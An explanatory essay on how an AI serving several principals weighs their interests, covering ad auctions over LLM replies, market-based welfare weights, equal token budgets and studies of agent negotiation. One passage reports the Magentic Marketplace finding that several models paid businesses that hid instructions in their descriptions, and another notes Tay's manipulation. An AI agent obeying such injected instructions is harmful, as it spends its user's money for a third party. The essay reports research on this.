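The school's expected reward is about 0.90, and by the formula in Soumalias and colleagues' paper its expected payment is about 0.41, for a gain of 0.49. The payment equals the penalty term in the objective, τ times the distance from the reference model. A lone advertiser thus pays the platform, not the user, for how far it pulls the reply away from what the user would otherwise have received.

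Calculating the best probabilities over all possible replies is impractical, so MOSAIC generates a limited number of candidate replies, collects the advertisers' valuations of each, and picks one at random using adjusted probabilities. Soumalias and colleagues prove that the result approaches the true maximum as the number of candidates grows. They also prove that each advertiser does best by reporting its true rewards, however few candidates there are. The standard method, in which each bidder pays the loss it causes to the others, guarantees that truthful reporting is best only if the platform finds the exact maximum.

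The tests of MOSAIC used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an openly available model, on 50 invented user questions, each with two invented advertisers. Each question was run with 25 random seeds, for 1,250 runs in total. When the model that wrote the candidates received short descriptions of the advertisers, four candidates matched the ideal probabilities better than twenty did without the descriptions, and twenty came close to the estimated ideal. This took about as much computation as five ordinary replies. Advertisers gained on average and the platform earned revenue. Without the descriptions, the candidates rarely mentioned the advertisers, and their rewards didn't improve.

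These results show that the method computes what it is supposed to, using a reasonable amount of computing resources. They provide little evidence about the effects of wealth, because the rewards came from comparing the probabilities that each advertiser's model and the reference model assigned to a reply. Nobody spent real money, and no advertiser had a larger budget than another.

### Do users who don't bid count?

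In a real market, the rewards would be amounts of money. MOSAIC assumes that an advertiser's utility is its reward minus its payment, so a dollar adds one unit of utility for every advertiser, and the sum of rewards is the total that advertisers would be willing to pay. A firm that would pay twice as much for the same reply has twice the weight. Firms that can't pay have no weight, and the auction may leave them worse off if the reply favours a competitor.

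The objective accounts for the user only through the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Soumalias and colleagues define "social welfare" as the advertisers' rewards plus τ times the logarithm of the reply's probability under the reference model, but this probability measures how typical the reply is, not how much it benefits the user. A harmless mention of a brand and a dangerous piece of advice carry the same penalty if they are equally unlikely under the reference model. In one of their examples, an advertiser called InstaTune is described as offering musical instruments and learning aids, but the resulting reply says it offers apps, software and games, and the objective has no term for whether that is true.

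The penalty doesn't depend on income, so it protects poor and rich users equally. Advertisers' rewards probably would depend on income, since a firm gains more from reaching someone with more money to spend. Replies to rich users would then move further from the reference model, so the auction could serve those users less well as readers while giving more weight to the firms that sell to them.

Soumalias and colleagues describe later work by Dirk Bergemann and others in which advertisers also have information about the user's interests, so their influence can improve the reply. Users still don't bid. A platform could instead add the user's reward to the sum. If it measured that reward by what the user would pay for a better answer, the same improvement would count for less when the user was poor.

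## What would an AI with these weights do for its principals?

An advertising auction lets bidders buy influence over an AI's reply. An AI's principals, the people or organisations it acts for, can also agree in advance on what a shared system should do. A family might share a household robot, and two countries might share a powerful system that neither wants the other to build alone. The principals then have to decide how much each one's interests count.

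### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

AI researchers often begin with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out its conditions. Every person must rank risky prospects consistently, so that they act as if they were maximising the expected value of a utility function. The AI must do the same. Whenever everybody prefers one prospect to another, the AI must prefer it too. The AI's utility function must then be

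w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

with weights that don't depend on the outcome.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a geometric argument for a closely related result. An AI can toss a coin at the start to decide which of two policies (complete plans of what to do in every situation) it will follow. Each principal's expected utility is then halfway between what the two policies would give them. By changing the odds, the AI can reach any other weighted average of the two, so the set of attainable utility combinations is convex, and every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. Concave utilities ensure this convexity in Negishi's economy, but an AI that can randomise doesn't need them. In Goeree's example, where the market gives two people a utility of 0.385 each, an AI could toss a coin and give everything to the winner, for an expected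 utility of 0.5 each. Both would prefer this to the market outcome if their utility numbers also describe their attitudes to risk.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that maximising one player's utility and ignoring the other's is Pareto optimal, although no two nations would agree to it. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be, and thought each equally likely, would want the highest average utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that any comparison of different people's utilities needs a moral justification, which utility theory alone can't provide.

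Developers who train language models on people's ratings rarely choose weights explicitly, but their methods imply some. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method, is equivalent to a Borda count when it pools ratings from many people. A Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by its place in every voter's ranking. The scores don't depend on how strongly the raters feel or how much they own.

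Negishi's weights are another way to fill the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe the first welfare theorem as a form of alignment between the market outcome and a social welfare function that weights people by their initial endowments, so someone who starts with little has a low weight. They trace this to the choice of the Pareto criterion as the measure of welfare. That isn't quite right, since any set of positive weights leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome, and the endowments determine which set matches the market outcome.

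### Three owners of one AI

Suppose a firm, a university and a town own an AI that produces 100 units of service. The firm's stake gives it 70 units, the university's gives it 20 and the town's gives it 10. The owners must also choose one setting, t, for the whole system, such as how cautious the AI is with risky requests. The firm's ideal is 0, and the ideal of both the university and the town is 1. Each owner's utility is

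log(service) − (t − own ideal)².

An extra unit of service adds 1/70 to the firm's utility, 1/20 to the university's and 1/10 to the town's, so their Negishi weights are 70, 20 and 10. An AI that maximises the weighted sum of their utilities divides the service in the same proportions. It sets t to the weighted average of the three ideals, which is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3, because this minimises the weighted sum of the squared distances.

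| Rule | Firm's service | University's service | Town's service | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Equal weights | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.67 |
| Stakes for service, one vote each on t | 70 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Stakes for service, votes in proportion to stakes on t | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

With Negishi weights, the firm loses 0.09 units of utility from the setting, and the university and the town lose 0.49 each. With equal weights, the firm loses 0.44 and the others lose 0.11 each. Under either vote, the winners lose nothing and each loser loses a full unit. Unlike a weighted sum, in which every owner's preferences affect the setting, a vote follows the majority however far the result is from what the minority wants.

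The weights are proportional to the stakes only because utility is logarithmic. Suppose the owners' marginal utility from service falls faster, with η = 2, and each owner keeps the same units. The weights are then proportional to the squares of the stakes, 4,900 to 400 to 100, and the AI sets t at 0.09. The firm owns 70 percent of the service but has 91 percent of the influence over the setting. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's description of the weights as endowments is exact for logarithmic utility but understates a large owner's advantage when η is above 1.

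### What counts as an endowment?

The stakes in the example cover the service but not the setting, and the right to control the setting also has value. If the owners can pay each other in units of service to move t, with a separate price for each owner as in the scheme Hammond describes for pollution, the market outcome depends on who controls the setting at the start.

| Who controls the setting at the start | Firm's service | University's service | Town's service | t |
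|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, which would keep it at 0 | 77.7 | 14.9 | 7.4 | 0.22 |
| The university and the town, which would keep it at 1 | 46.7 | 35.5 | 17.8 | 0.53 |

In the first case the university and the town pay the firm 7.7 units to raise t a little. In the second the firm pays 23.3 units to lower it. The stakes in the service are the same in both, but the university's Negishi weight is more than twice as large in the second. The original answer of 0.3 lies between the two because it changes the setting without anyone paying. Lang and colleagues found that the weights in climate policy also depend on who has a right to the atmosphere. With only three owners, each would bargain instead of taking prices as given, so the real outcome could differ from both rows.

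Stakes in a real AI system would be harder to measure. The firm may have paid for the computer chips, the university may have contributed research, and the town may own the land and issue the building permit. Chips and land have market prices, but a permit has none, and selling one would be corrupt. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people can't fully trade some of the things they value, such as a right to fair treatment or caring for their own children. The town's stake would be 10 if only things with a price counted, but if nothing can run without the permit, the town can block the project, and so can the firm by withholding its chips. Three owners who each have that power could just as easily settle on equal shares as on 70, 20 and 10.

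A rule that counts the power to block as an endowment rewards whoever can do the most damage by leaving. It also gives owners a reason to exaggerate. Critch mentions that a party may seek a higher weight by overstating how well it would do without an agreement. A rule that ignores the power to block may produce weights that the strongest party refuses to accept.

Negishi's method finds the weights by balancing people's budgets, so it can't single out one set of weights when nobody owns a share of what is being divided. Suppose a government releases a free assistant for the whole country, with a limited amount of computing time to share out, and nobody starts with a budget of that time. The government could assign shares of the time first, but choosing the shares amounts to choosing the weights. It could instead base the weights on what people own outside the system, but the rich would then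 get more help from a public service, and the fact that markets work this way elsewhere would hardly justify that.

People with no stake in the system have a weight of zero. If the town's stake were zero, it would get no service, and the AI would set t at 0.22, the weighted average of the firm's and the university's ideals. Its residents would have no influence on how cautious the AI is, even if they were the people most at risk. Future generations and most bystanders are in the same position.

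### Would every owner agree to join?

The strongest argument for Negishi weights is that they give people a reason to take part. In a competitive market, everyone can afford to keep what they own, so they trade it only for something they like at least as much. A planner who picks the market outcome therefore makes nobody worse off than they would be on their own.

Equal weights offer no such guarantee. In the first grain and cloth economy, Ada began with 90 sacks and 60 rolls and Ben with 10 sacks and 40 rolls. A planner with equal weights gives Ada 50 of each, and she would do better by keeping her own goods. To be no worse off by joining, Ada needs at least 73.5 percent of everything and Ben needs at least 20 percent, so any weight for Ada between 0.735 and 0.8 would keep them both in. The market's weight of 0.75 is in that range, but so are many others. If there are thousands of people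 like Ada and thousands like Ben, groups of them can also leave and trade among themselves. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that, as the numbers grow, the only outcomes that no group would gain by leaving are the competitive ones. Three owners of one AI are too few for that argument, so the aim of keeping everyone in narrows the range of weights but doesn't determine them.

Participation matters more for AI than for grain and cloth because the alternative may be dangerous. Critch argues that parties who can't agree on the policy of a shared system will fall back on separate systems. A couple might end up with two household robots working against each other, and two countries could enter an arms race that leaves each with less time to make its system safe. Critch and Russell suggest that people are more likely to share AI systems that can approximate a Pareto-optimal compromise.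 A country that contributes most of the resources but receives only an equal share of the benefits has a reason to build its own system instead.

The guarantee can fail, however, when the owners have to share a setting. Suppose the firm, the university and the town could split their AI into three, each keeping its units of service and choosing its own t. All three would be better off than with the Negishi weights, because the shared system gives them the same service at a setting none of them wants. The university and the town therefore gain from sharing only if the shared AI produces more service than the separate ones would. With weights of 70, 20 and 10, it must produce 63 percent more.

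A 25 percent increase is enough if the shares can change. With 125 units in total, the firm could take about 80, the university 30 and the town 15, with t at 0.36, and each would do about as well as on its own. The corresponding weights are 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12. The two smaller owners' weights are larger than their stakes because those owners give up more on the setting. With equal weights, the pool would have to produce 3.3 times as much as the separate systems before the firm gained.

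If the system can't be split, the comparison depends on what happens when talks fail. If the owners would keep their service and vote on the setting, with one vote each, the result is t = 1. Moving from there to the Negishi setting of 0.3 would raise the firm's utility by 0.91 and lower that of the other two by 0.49 each, so the firm would want the Negishi weights and the others would refuse them.

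Even where everyone gains, the gain is relative to where they started. A principal with no money and no computing power may accept a very small weight because it would otherwise get nothing. Its acceptance is evidence that it is better off with the deal than without it, but is little evidence of whether the deal is fair.

### When principals expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem requires the principals to agree on how likely different events are. Critch and Russell give an example in which they disagree. A robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get 30 units of utility from the whole cake, 20 from half and none from nothing. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green. If the robot treats the colour as a bet, giving Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green,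 each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units, compared with 20 from an even split.

No robot with fixed weights can do this. If Alice's share of the weight is between a third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake in half. If it is less than a third, Bob always gets everything, and if it is more than two thirds, Alice does. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy instead has to use

weight on principal i = wᵢ × the probability that principal i gave to what the AI has observed.

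Here wᵢ is principal i's starting weight. The AI also has to use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that principal. With equal starting weights and a red cake, Alice's weight is nine times Bob's, so she gets the whole cake.

The same formula comes out of Negishi's market if people can trade promises that depend on events. Each person buys promises of service for an event until

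probability they give the event × marginal utility in that event = λᵢ × price of the promise.

A planner who wants to match this has to multiply each person's Negishi weight by the probability they gave the event.

In the three-owner example, suppose the owners disagree about whether a law will pass next year. The firm thinks the chance is 80 percent, the university 50 percent and the town 20 percent. The law would not affect the AI or its output. With starting weights of 70, 20 and 10, the weights become 56, 10 and 2 if the law passes, and 14, 10 and 8 if it doesn't.

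| | Firm's service | University's service | Town's service | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law passes | 82.4 | 14.7 | 2.9 | 0.18 |
| The law doesn't pass | 43.8 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 0.56 |

Each owner expects, based on its own forecast, to do better than it would with fixed weights. But once the law passes, the town has 2.9 units instead of 10 and good reason to want its old stake back. Critch and Russell recognise this problem, since their hopes for such contracts depend on the principals upholding them after the implicit bets are settled.

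A more basic objection is that Alice and Bob can't both be right. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, the bet gives them 30 units in total, and an even split gives them 40. Anyone who wanted the best for both and held any single view about the colour would split the cake. The bet is efficient only because the AI judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. This is reasonable if the principals insist on it, but it is a weak reason to call the outcome good for them.

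The shifts in weight also accumulate. If ten independent events like the law all went the way the firm expected, the firm's weight relative to the town's would rise from 7 to more than 7 million. A principal with poor forecasts would lose nearly all its influence, even over matters unrelated to the forecasts. The rule also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising them. If the firm expects the law to pass because it has spoken to the legislators, the town is betting against someone with inside information. Critch suggests that a party with better information could instead share it in return for a higher weight.

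### One AI or many?

Each principal could have its own AI, and these AIs could trade with each other instead of one AI computing the market outcome. Under the conditions of the welfare theorems, both arrangements produce the same outcome, as REMIND's Negishi and Nash modes do when there are no externalities.

A single AI has to learn every principal's preferences, whereas a trading agent needs to know only its owner's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use this difference to argue against one system that optimises the preferences of all humanity. They cite the Austrian economists' argument that no central planner can gather the information that prices summarise, and work showing that decentralised decisions can sometimes take exponentially less computation. But computing an equilibrium is hard in general, so trading agents are not guaranteed to reach one quickly either.

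Their political objection is stronger. Every developer able to build such a planner answers to investors and governments, so an impartial planner is unlikely, and it would give its owners enormous power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer many AI systems that follow norms negotiated by the people affected. They see little loss in each party running its own system when agreement fails and the systems barely affect outsiders, but they worry that separate systems with serious side effects could end up in destructive conflict. Trading agents, like markets, handle such side effects badly. If the risks that the firm's AI takes don't affect the university, each AI can choose its own setting. If they do, no trade will account for the harm unless someone has created a tradable right.

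*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a different arrangement, in which one user consults several AIs that each serve their maker's interests. It assumes that some weighted sum of the AIs' utility functions, plus a constant, comes close to the user's own. For example, a doctor might consult several AIs that each favour one drug company's products but otherwise want patients to recover, so that the biases cancel out in the average. Under further conditions, which vary by theorem, competition then gives the user nearly as much utility as a perfectly aligned AI would. In one version, the user tests all the AIs and picks the best, and the result holds whatever the distribution of cases.

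This result only requires that the weights exist, so nobody has to choose or know them. That makes it attractive for a single user facing biased providers. But the model has only one user, so it doesn't cover how competing AIs would divide scarce service between a rich user and a poor one.

### Do better agents get more for their owners?

In a competitive market everyone takes prices as given, so bargaining skill is useless. It may matter when agents haggle over individual items, and researchers have begun to measure whether an agent's quality changes what its owner gets.

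Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models negotiate as buyers and sellers of real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. Each pair of models bargained over 50 products at five buyer budgets. Stronger models got larger discounts as buyers and conceded less as sellers. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Against a fixed weak seller, the best and worst buyers got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart, while against a fixed weak buyer, changing the seller moved the discount by up to 14.9 points. Among Qwen models, negotiating results improved with size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

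Zhu and colleagues warn that access to stronger models could reinforce economic inequality, but they also found that buyers with small budgets got much bigger discounts than buyers with large budgets on the same products. Agents with large budgets settled more readily, although they were told to get the lowest possible price. They may have treated the budget as a hint about what to pay. No real money changed hands, and a language model estimated the wholesale costs, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

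Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the question with real people and real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude, its AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Claude agents then negotiated with each other on the employees' behalf, without human involvement. The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The participants exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

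| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |

The average price across all runs was about $20, so the better agent was worth roughly 13 percent of the price to a seller and 12 percent to a buyer. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold the same one to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices of people who gave them. Because agents were assigned at random, the result is more convincing than it would be if people had chosen their own. But the participants were volunteers from one company,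 and the price estimates cover only items that sold, so the estimates may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

Owners can lose on more than price. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly from Microsoft, simulates a market in which agents act for customers looking for a restaurant or a contractor. A customer gains only if the purchase includes everything they asked for, and the gain is its dollar value to them minus the price. When the search tool gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total. Customers did worse with ordinary search, and longer lists of results didn't help. Going from three results to a hundred cut total customer welfare by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

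The models also differed in how easily businesses could fool them. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses invent awards or customer reviews, or hide instructions to the agent in their descriptions. These tactics hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to businesses that used hidden instructions. Every model had a strong tendency to accept the first offer. Agents picked it 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never picked the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The market then rewards speed over price and quality, and the outcome need not be efficient for any set of weights.

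These results compare whole markets that ran on different models, whereas Project Deal compares people in the same market. They also add up customers' gains in dollars, which matters less than it would in a real market because each simulated customer values what they want at twice its average price, whatever their income.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that, in simulated supply-chain bargaining, a model's tier significantly affected how often the agents reached agreement, how long they took and how much of the possible gain they achieved. They agreed 98.9 percent of the time, but took about three rounds where ideally rational bargainers would take 1.25. After losses from delay, they kept 66 percent of the possible gain, compared with 96 percent for the rational benchmark. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's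 size and its bargaining performance, except within Google's Gemini series. The two findings are compatible because size is only a rough guide to skill when the models come from different developers. In the MERIT tests, buyers did worse against a monopolist whichever model they used, so a good agent doesn't make up for a lack of competition.

The evidence that an agent's quality affects its owner's results is fairly strong, although the size of the effect varies widely with the setting and the models. So a good agent works like an extra endowment. Suppose someone lives entirely on what an agent sells for them, and a better agent raises their income by 13 percent, as in Project Deal. Their Negishi weight would also rise by 13 percent with logarithmic utility, and by about 20 percent with η = 1.5. If better agents cost more, people who already have high weights will be the ones who can afford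 to raise them.

The people who lose out may not notice. Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides. Deals averaged 4.05 for Opus agents and 4.06 for Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. With the shared AI, by contrast, the town could read its weight of 10 in the agreement and object to it.

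## Can an AI use the market method without favouring the wealthy?

Negishi's weights depend on what people own, so a designer can change them by changing what people own inside the system. One way is to give everyone the same budget of artificial money and let them buy shares of what the AI provides. Economists call the result a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, which Hal Varian introduced in 1974 as a rule for dividing goods fairly.

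### Equal budgets of artificial money

Suppose Ada and Ben share an AI service that can supply 4 units of research, x, and 4 units of translation, y. Ada's utility is x^0.75 y^0.25 and Ben's is x^0.25 y^0.75. Each receives 100 tokens, which are worthless outside the system. Whatever the prices, Ada spends three quarters of her tokens on research and Ben spends three quarters of his on translation. Together they spend 100 tokens on research and 100 on translation, so a unit of either costs 25 tokens. Ada buys 3 units of research and 1 of translation, and Ben buys 1 unit of research and 3 of translation.

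Neither Ada nor Ben prefers the other's bundle. Ada gets a utility of 2.28 from hers and would get 1.32 from Ben's, and Ben likewise gets 2.28 from his and would get 1.32 from Ada's. Equal budgets always lead to this kind of outcome, which economists call envy-free, because anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it. The outcome is also Pareto efficient by the first welfare theorem, and both people do better than they would with 2 units of each service, which would give each a utility of 2.

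Now suppose Ada has 300 tokens and Ben still has 100. Together they spend 250 tokens on research and 150 on translation, so the prices are 62.5 and 37.5. Ada gets 3.6 units of research and 2 of translation, and Ben gets 0.4 and 2. Ben has as much translation as Ada but only a ninth of her research, so he would prefer her bundle to his own. Ada's utility rises to 3.11 and his falls to 1.34.

Equal budgets don't make everyone equally well off. If a third person joins with Ada's tastes and their own 100 tokens, while supply stays the same, research becomes more expensive than translation. Ada and the newcomer each get a utility of 1.42, while Ben gets 1.68 because fewer people want what he wants. An even three-way split would give everyone 1.33, so all three still gain from trading.

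### The Eisenberg-Gale program

The budgets are fixed here, so Eisenberg and Gale's shortcut replaces the search for weights. The market outcome maximises

b₁ log u₁ + b₂ log u₂ + … + bₙ log uₙ

without using more of any good than exists. Here bᵢ is person i's budget. Maximising this sum is the same as maximising a weighted geometric mean of people's utilities, which computer scientists call Nash welfare.

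Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) set out the conditions in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare*. Each person's utility must be concave and must double whenever their bundle doubles, as Ada's and Ben's do. At the solution, every good has a shadow price, and each person has the bundle that maximises their budget times the logarithm of their utility, minus the bundle's cost. If someone bought one percent more of everything, their utility would rise by one percent, so the first term would rise by one percent of their budget. The cost would rise by one percent of what they spend. At the best bundle these two changes must be equal, so everyone spends exactly their budget, as they would in a market.

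The budgets are therefore the welfare weights on the logarithms of utility. The weight on utility itself is bᵢ/uᵢ, because the slope of the logarithm at uᵢ is 1/uᵢ. This is again Negishi's weight, the reciprocal of the marginal utility of a token, because with such utilities an extra token adds uᵢ/bᵢ. When Ada has 300 tokens and Ben has 100, the weights are 3 to 1 on their logarithms but only about 1.3 to 1 on their utilities. With equal budgets, both ratios are 1 to 1 in this example.

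Equal budgets thus give the same result as maximising the equally weighted sum of the logarithms of people's utilities. A utilitarian would want this if those logarithms measured wellbeing on a common scale. The case for equal budgets doesn't depend on that assumption, because multiplying Ben's utility by ten only adds a constant to the sum and leaves the outcome unchanged.

### How close is the program when its conditions fail?

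Suppose Ada and Ben share 4 hours of computing time. Ada's utility is her number of hours and Ben's is the square root of his. With equal budgets, the market gives each 2 hours. The Eisenberg-Gale program gives Ada 2.67 and Ben 1.33, because the logarithm of Ben's utility is half the logarithm of his hours. At the program's prices, Ben spends only half his budget.

Squaring Ben's utility numbers repairs this example, since his ranking of outcomes stays the same. No such repair exists for someone whose priorities shift as their budget grows, such as a user who wants a fixed amount of translation before anything else. Finding a market equilibrium can then be as hard as the PPAD problems, even when each person's utility is a sum of simple functions of single goods. The program remains quick to solve for any concave utilities, so Garg and colleagues worked out how far its answer can be from a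 market's:

- For all concave utilities, everyone gets at least half the utility they could afford at the program's prices. With equal budgets, everyone also values their own bundle at least half as much as anyone else's.
- For a broad class of utilities, including every sum of separate concave functions of each good, everyone gets at least half of what they would get in any equilibrium, even the one that suits them best.
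- In the other direction, every equilibrium reaches at least 69 percent of the highest possible Nash welfare, and in some economies it does no better.

These are guarantees for the worst case, and losing half one's utility is a lot. The fraction lost also depends on the numbers chosen to represent utility. In the computing-time example, Ben gets 71 percent of the utility he could afford, but only half of the hours.

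One advantage of the program is that it gives a single set of utilities, whereas the market may have several equilibria. Garg and colleagues give an example in which one person's utility differs between two equilibria by a factor that grows with the number of people. They also show that no method can guarantee everyone nearly as much utility as they would get in their favourite equilibrium. Outside the broad class, though, some people may do far better in a market than under the program.

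Goods that come in whole units cause a different problem, because an equilibrium with equal budgets may not exist. If two people have 100 tokens each and both want the only evening slot on a robot, no price makes exactly one of them buy it. Eric Budish's solution, designed for assigning students to courses, makes the budgets slightly unequal and lets the market clear only approximately. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) proposes random budgets, with prices at which demand equals supply on average. But if several people draw large budgets and ask for the same bundle, the designer may not be able to supply them all.

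### Tokens for AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, proposes equal budgets for personal AI agents. Each user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agent would bid for computing power, data sets or priority for urgent tasks. The proposal follows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wanted people's shares to reflect their ambitions but not their starting wealth, and who considered an auction fair only if nobody envied another person's share. Agents could also pay each other. If two users want the same holiday flat, the agent whose user cares less could give way and spend the compensation on something its user wants more.

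Tomašev and colleagues propose a design but do not test it, and they point out some weaknesses. More capable agents may bid better with the same budget. Anthropic's Project Deal supports this concern. The stronger model got buyers a 12 percent discount, and at that discount 100 tokens buy as much as about 114 would for others. People who have no agent, or don't want one, get nothing from the auction unless the designer adds another way to represent them.

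The currency also has to stay separate from ordinary money. If users can sell tokens for dollars, the rich will buy them and the budgets will gradually come to reflect wealth again. But banning such sales can leave a poor user worse off, because they might prefer $50 to the tokens. Tomašev and colleagues suggest regulating the exchange between the two currencies, and describe a system that issues new tokens regularly. Regular issues would limit how long a purchase of tokens could distort the shares.

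Tokens work best for things people use separately. A setting everybody shares, such as how cautious the AI is, would again need a separate price for each user.

### Two other routes

A designer could instead give everyone's utility equal weight and add the limits on redistribution as constraints, as Lang does for climate policy. Suppose Ada paid for three quarters of the service and could have 3 units of research and 3 of translation if she left, while Ben could have 1 of each. The constraint is that neither may end up worse off than they would be on their own.

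| Rule | Ada's research and translation | Ben's research and translation | Ada's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each on their own | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Market with budgets of 3 to 1 | 3.6 and 2 | 0.4 and 2 | 3.11 | 1.34 |
| Equal weights, nobody worse off than alone | 3.54 and 1.83 | 0.46 and 2.17 | 3.00 | 1.47 |
| Equal budgets | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 2.28 | 2.28 |

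The constrained planner gives Ben the whole gain from sharing, while Ada gets some of it in the market with unequal budgets. Equal budgets would leave Ada worse off than she would be on her own.

Edgeworth's weights, as Argenziano and Gilboa derived them, count every just-noticeable improvement equally for everyone. Each of the routes requires different knowledge:

| Route | What the designer must know about people | What the designer must decide |
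|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | Which bundles each person prefers | What goes into the pool, and who gets a budget |
| Equal weights with constraints | How much better off each outcome makes each person, on a common scale | Which outcomes are really impossible |
| Edgeworth's weights | How many noticeable steps separate the outcomes for each person | Whether every step matters equally |

Equal budgets require the least information, but they ignore differences in need. Suppose two users share 120 minutes of computing time, and one is blind and needs twice as much time for the same help because the AI has to describe every image. Equal budgets give each user 60 minutes, so the blind user gets half as much help as the other.

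With equal weights, the split depends on η. If η = 1, the planner also gives each user 60 minutes. At 1.34, the highest of the happiness-survey estimates, the blind user gets about 65 minutes and the other about 55. At 0.5, the blind user gets only 40 minutes, because the extra time would produce more utility for the other user. Edgeworth's weights would give the blind user more only if that user noticed more differences in the help received. A designer who wants both users to get the same help has to give the blind user a larger budget, and so has to decide which needs deserve one.

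### Can people gain by misreporting?

If people report their preferences, the system can calculate the equilibrium itself and nobody needs a skilled bidder, but people may then have a reason to lie. In the example with equal budgets, suppose Ada claims that her exponents are 0.58 and 0.42 instead of 0.75 and 0.25. Her apparent demand for research falls, which makes research cheaper, and she gets 2.8 units of research and 1.43 of translation. Her true utility rises by 4 percent, and Ben's falls by 7 percent.

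The gain shrinks quickly as the number of people grows. With ten people like Ada, ten like Ben and ten times the supply, one person can raise their utility by at most about 0.02 percent by lying, because they can hardly move the prices. *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for goods that come in whole units. It describes lotteries over allocations that are efficient and envy-free, and that leave people in large economies with little to gain by misreporting. These results are reassuring for a platform with millions of users, but not for a system shared by three organisations.

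With equal budgets, nobody gains by exaggerating what they own, but anyone who can register more than once gets extra budgets. In the three-owner example, the firm could set up two subsidiaries and collect three of the five budgets, so the system needs reliable proof of who each principal is.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study an AI that learns what several people want by watching them act, and then maximises the sum of their utilities. They apply Allan Gibbard's 1978 theorem, which implies that if everyone has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what others do, the method must be a random mixture of two kinds of rule. One kind allows only two outcomes and the other lets a single person choose, so neither suits an AI that serves many people.

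Fickinger and colleagues show that, for a common way of learning from demonstrations, a computer can quickly find a person's best misleading demonstration, so complexity may not stop people from lying. The person acts as if they liked something more than they do, to pull the AI's compromise towards it. In a small simulated grid world, the best demonstration differed from what the person would have done alone and depended on what the others showed. The paper also cites the real case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters got it to post racist remarks in less than a day.

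Their remedy is to learn from behaviour whose direct results matter to the person, which they call a "collegial" setting. Someone who does a job badly to mislead the AI then bears the bad result. They prove that everyone does best by being honest if people care enough about the direct results of their own actions. In a vote among three people over three options, a voter could gain by lying for a third of possible preferences. If the voter's own choice also had a direct effect on them that mattered as much as the group's decision, that share fell to a ninth.

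A token market already provides some of this protection, because a person who asks for the wrong bundle receives it. Ada gains only 4 percent, partly because she ends up with less research than she would like.

Developers face the same problem when they pay people to rate a language model's answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misrepresenting their preferences. A weaker version allows a gain up to a small fixed limit, which is probably the more useful standard given Gibbard's theorem.

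### Rankings instead of utilities

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, object to adding up people's utilities because the result depends on the scale of each person's utility, which an AI can't learn from behaviour. They instead use only each person's ranking of policies.

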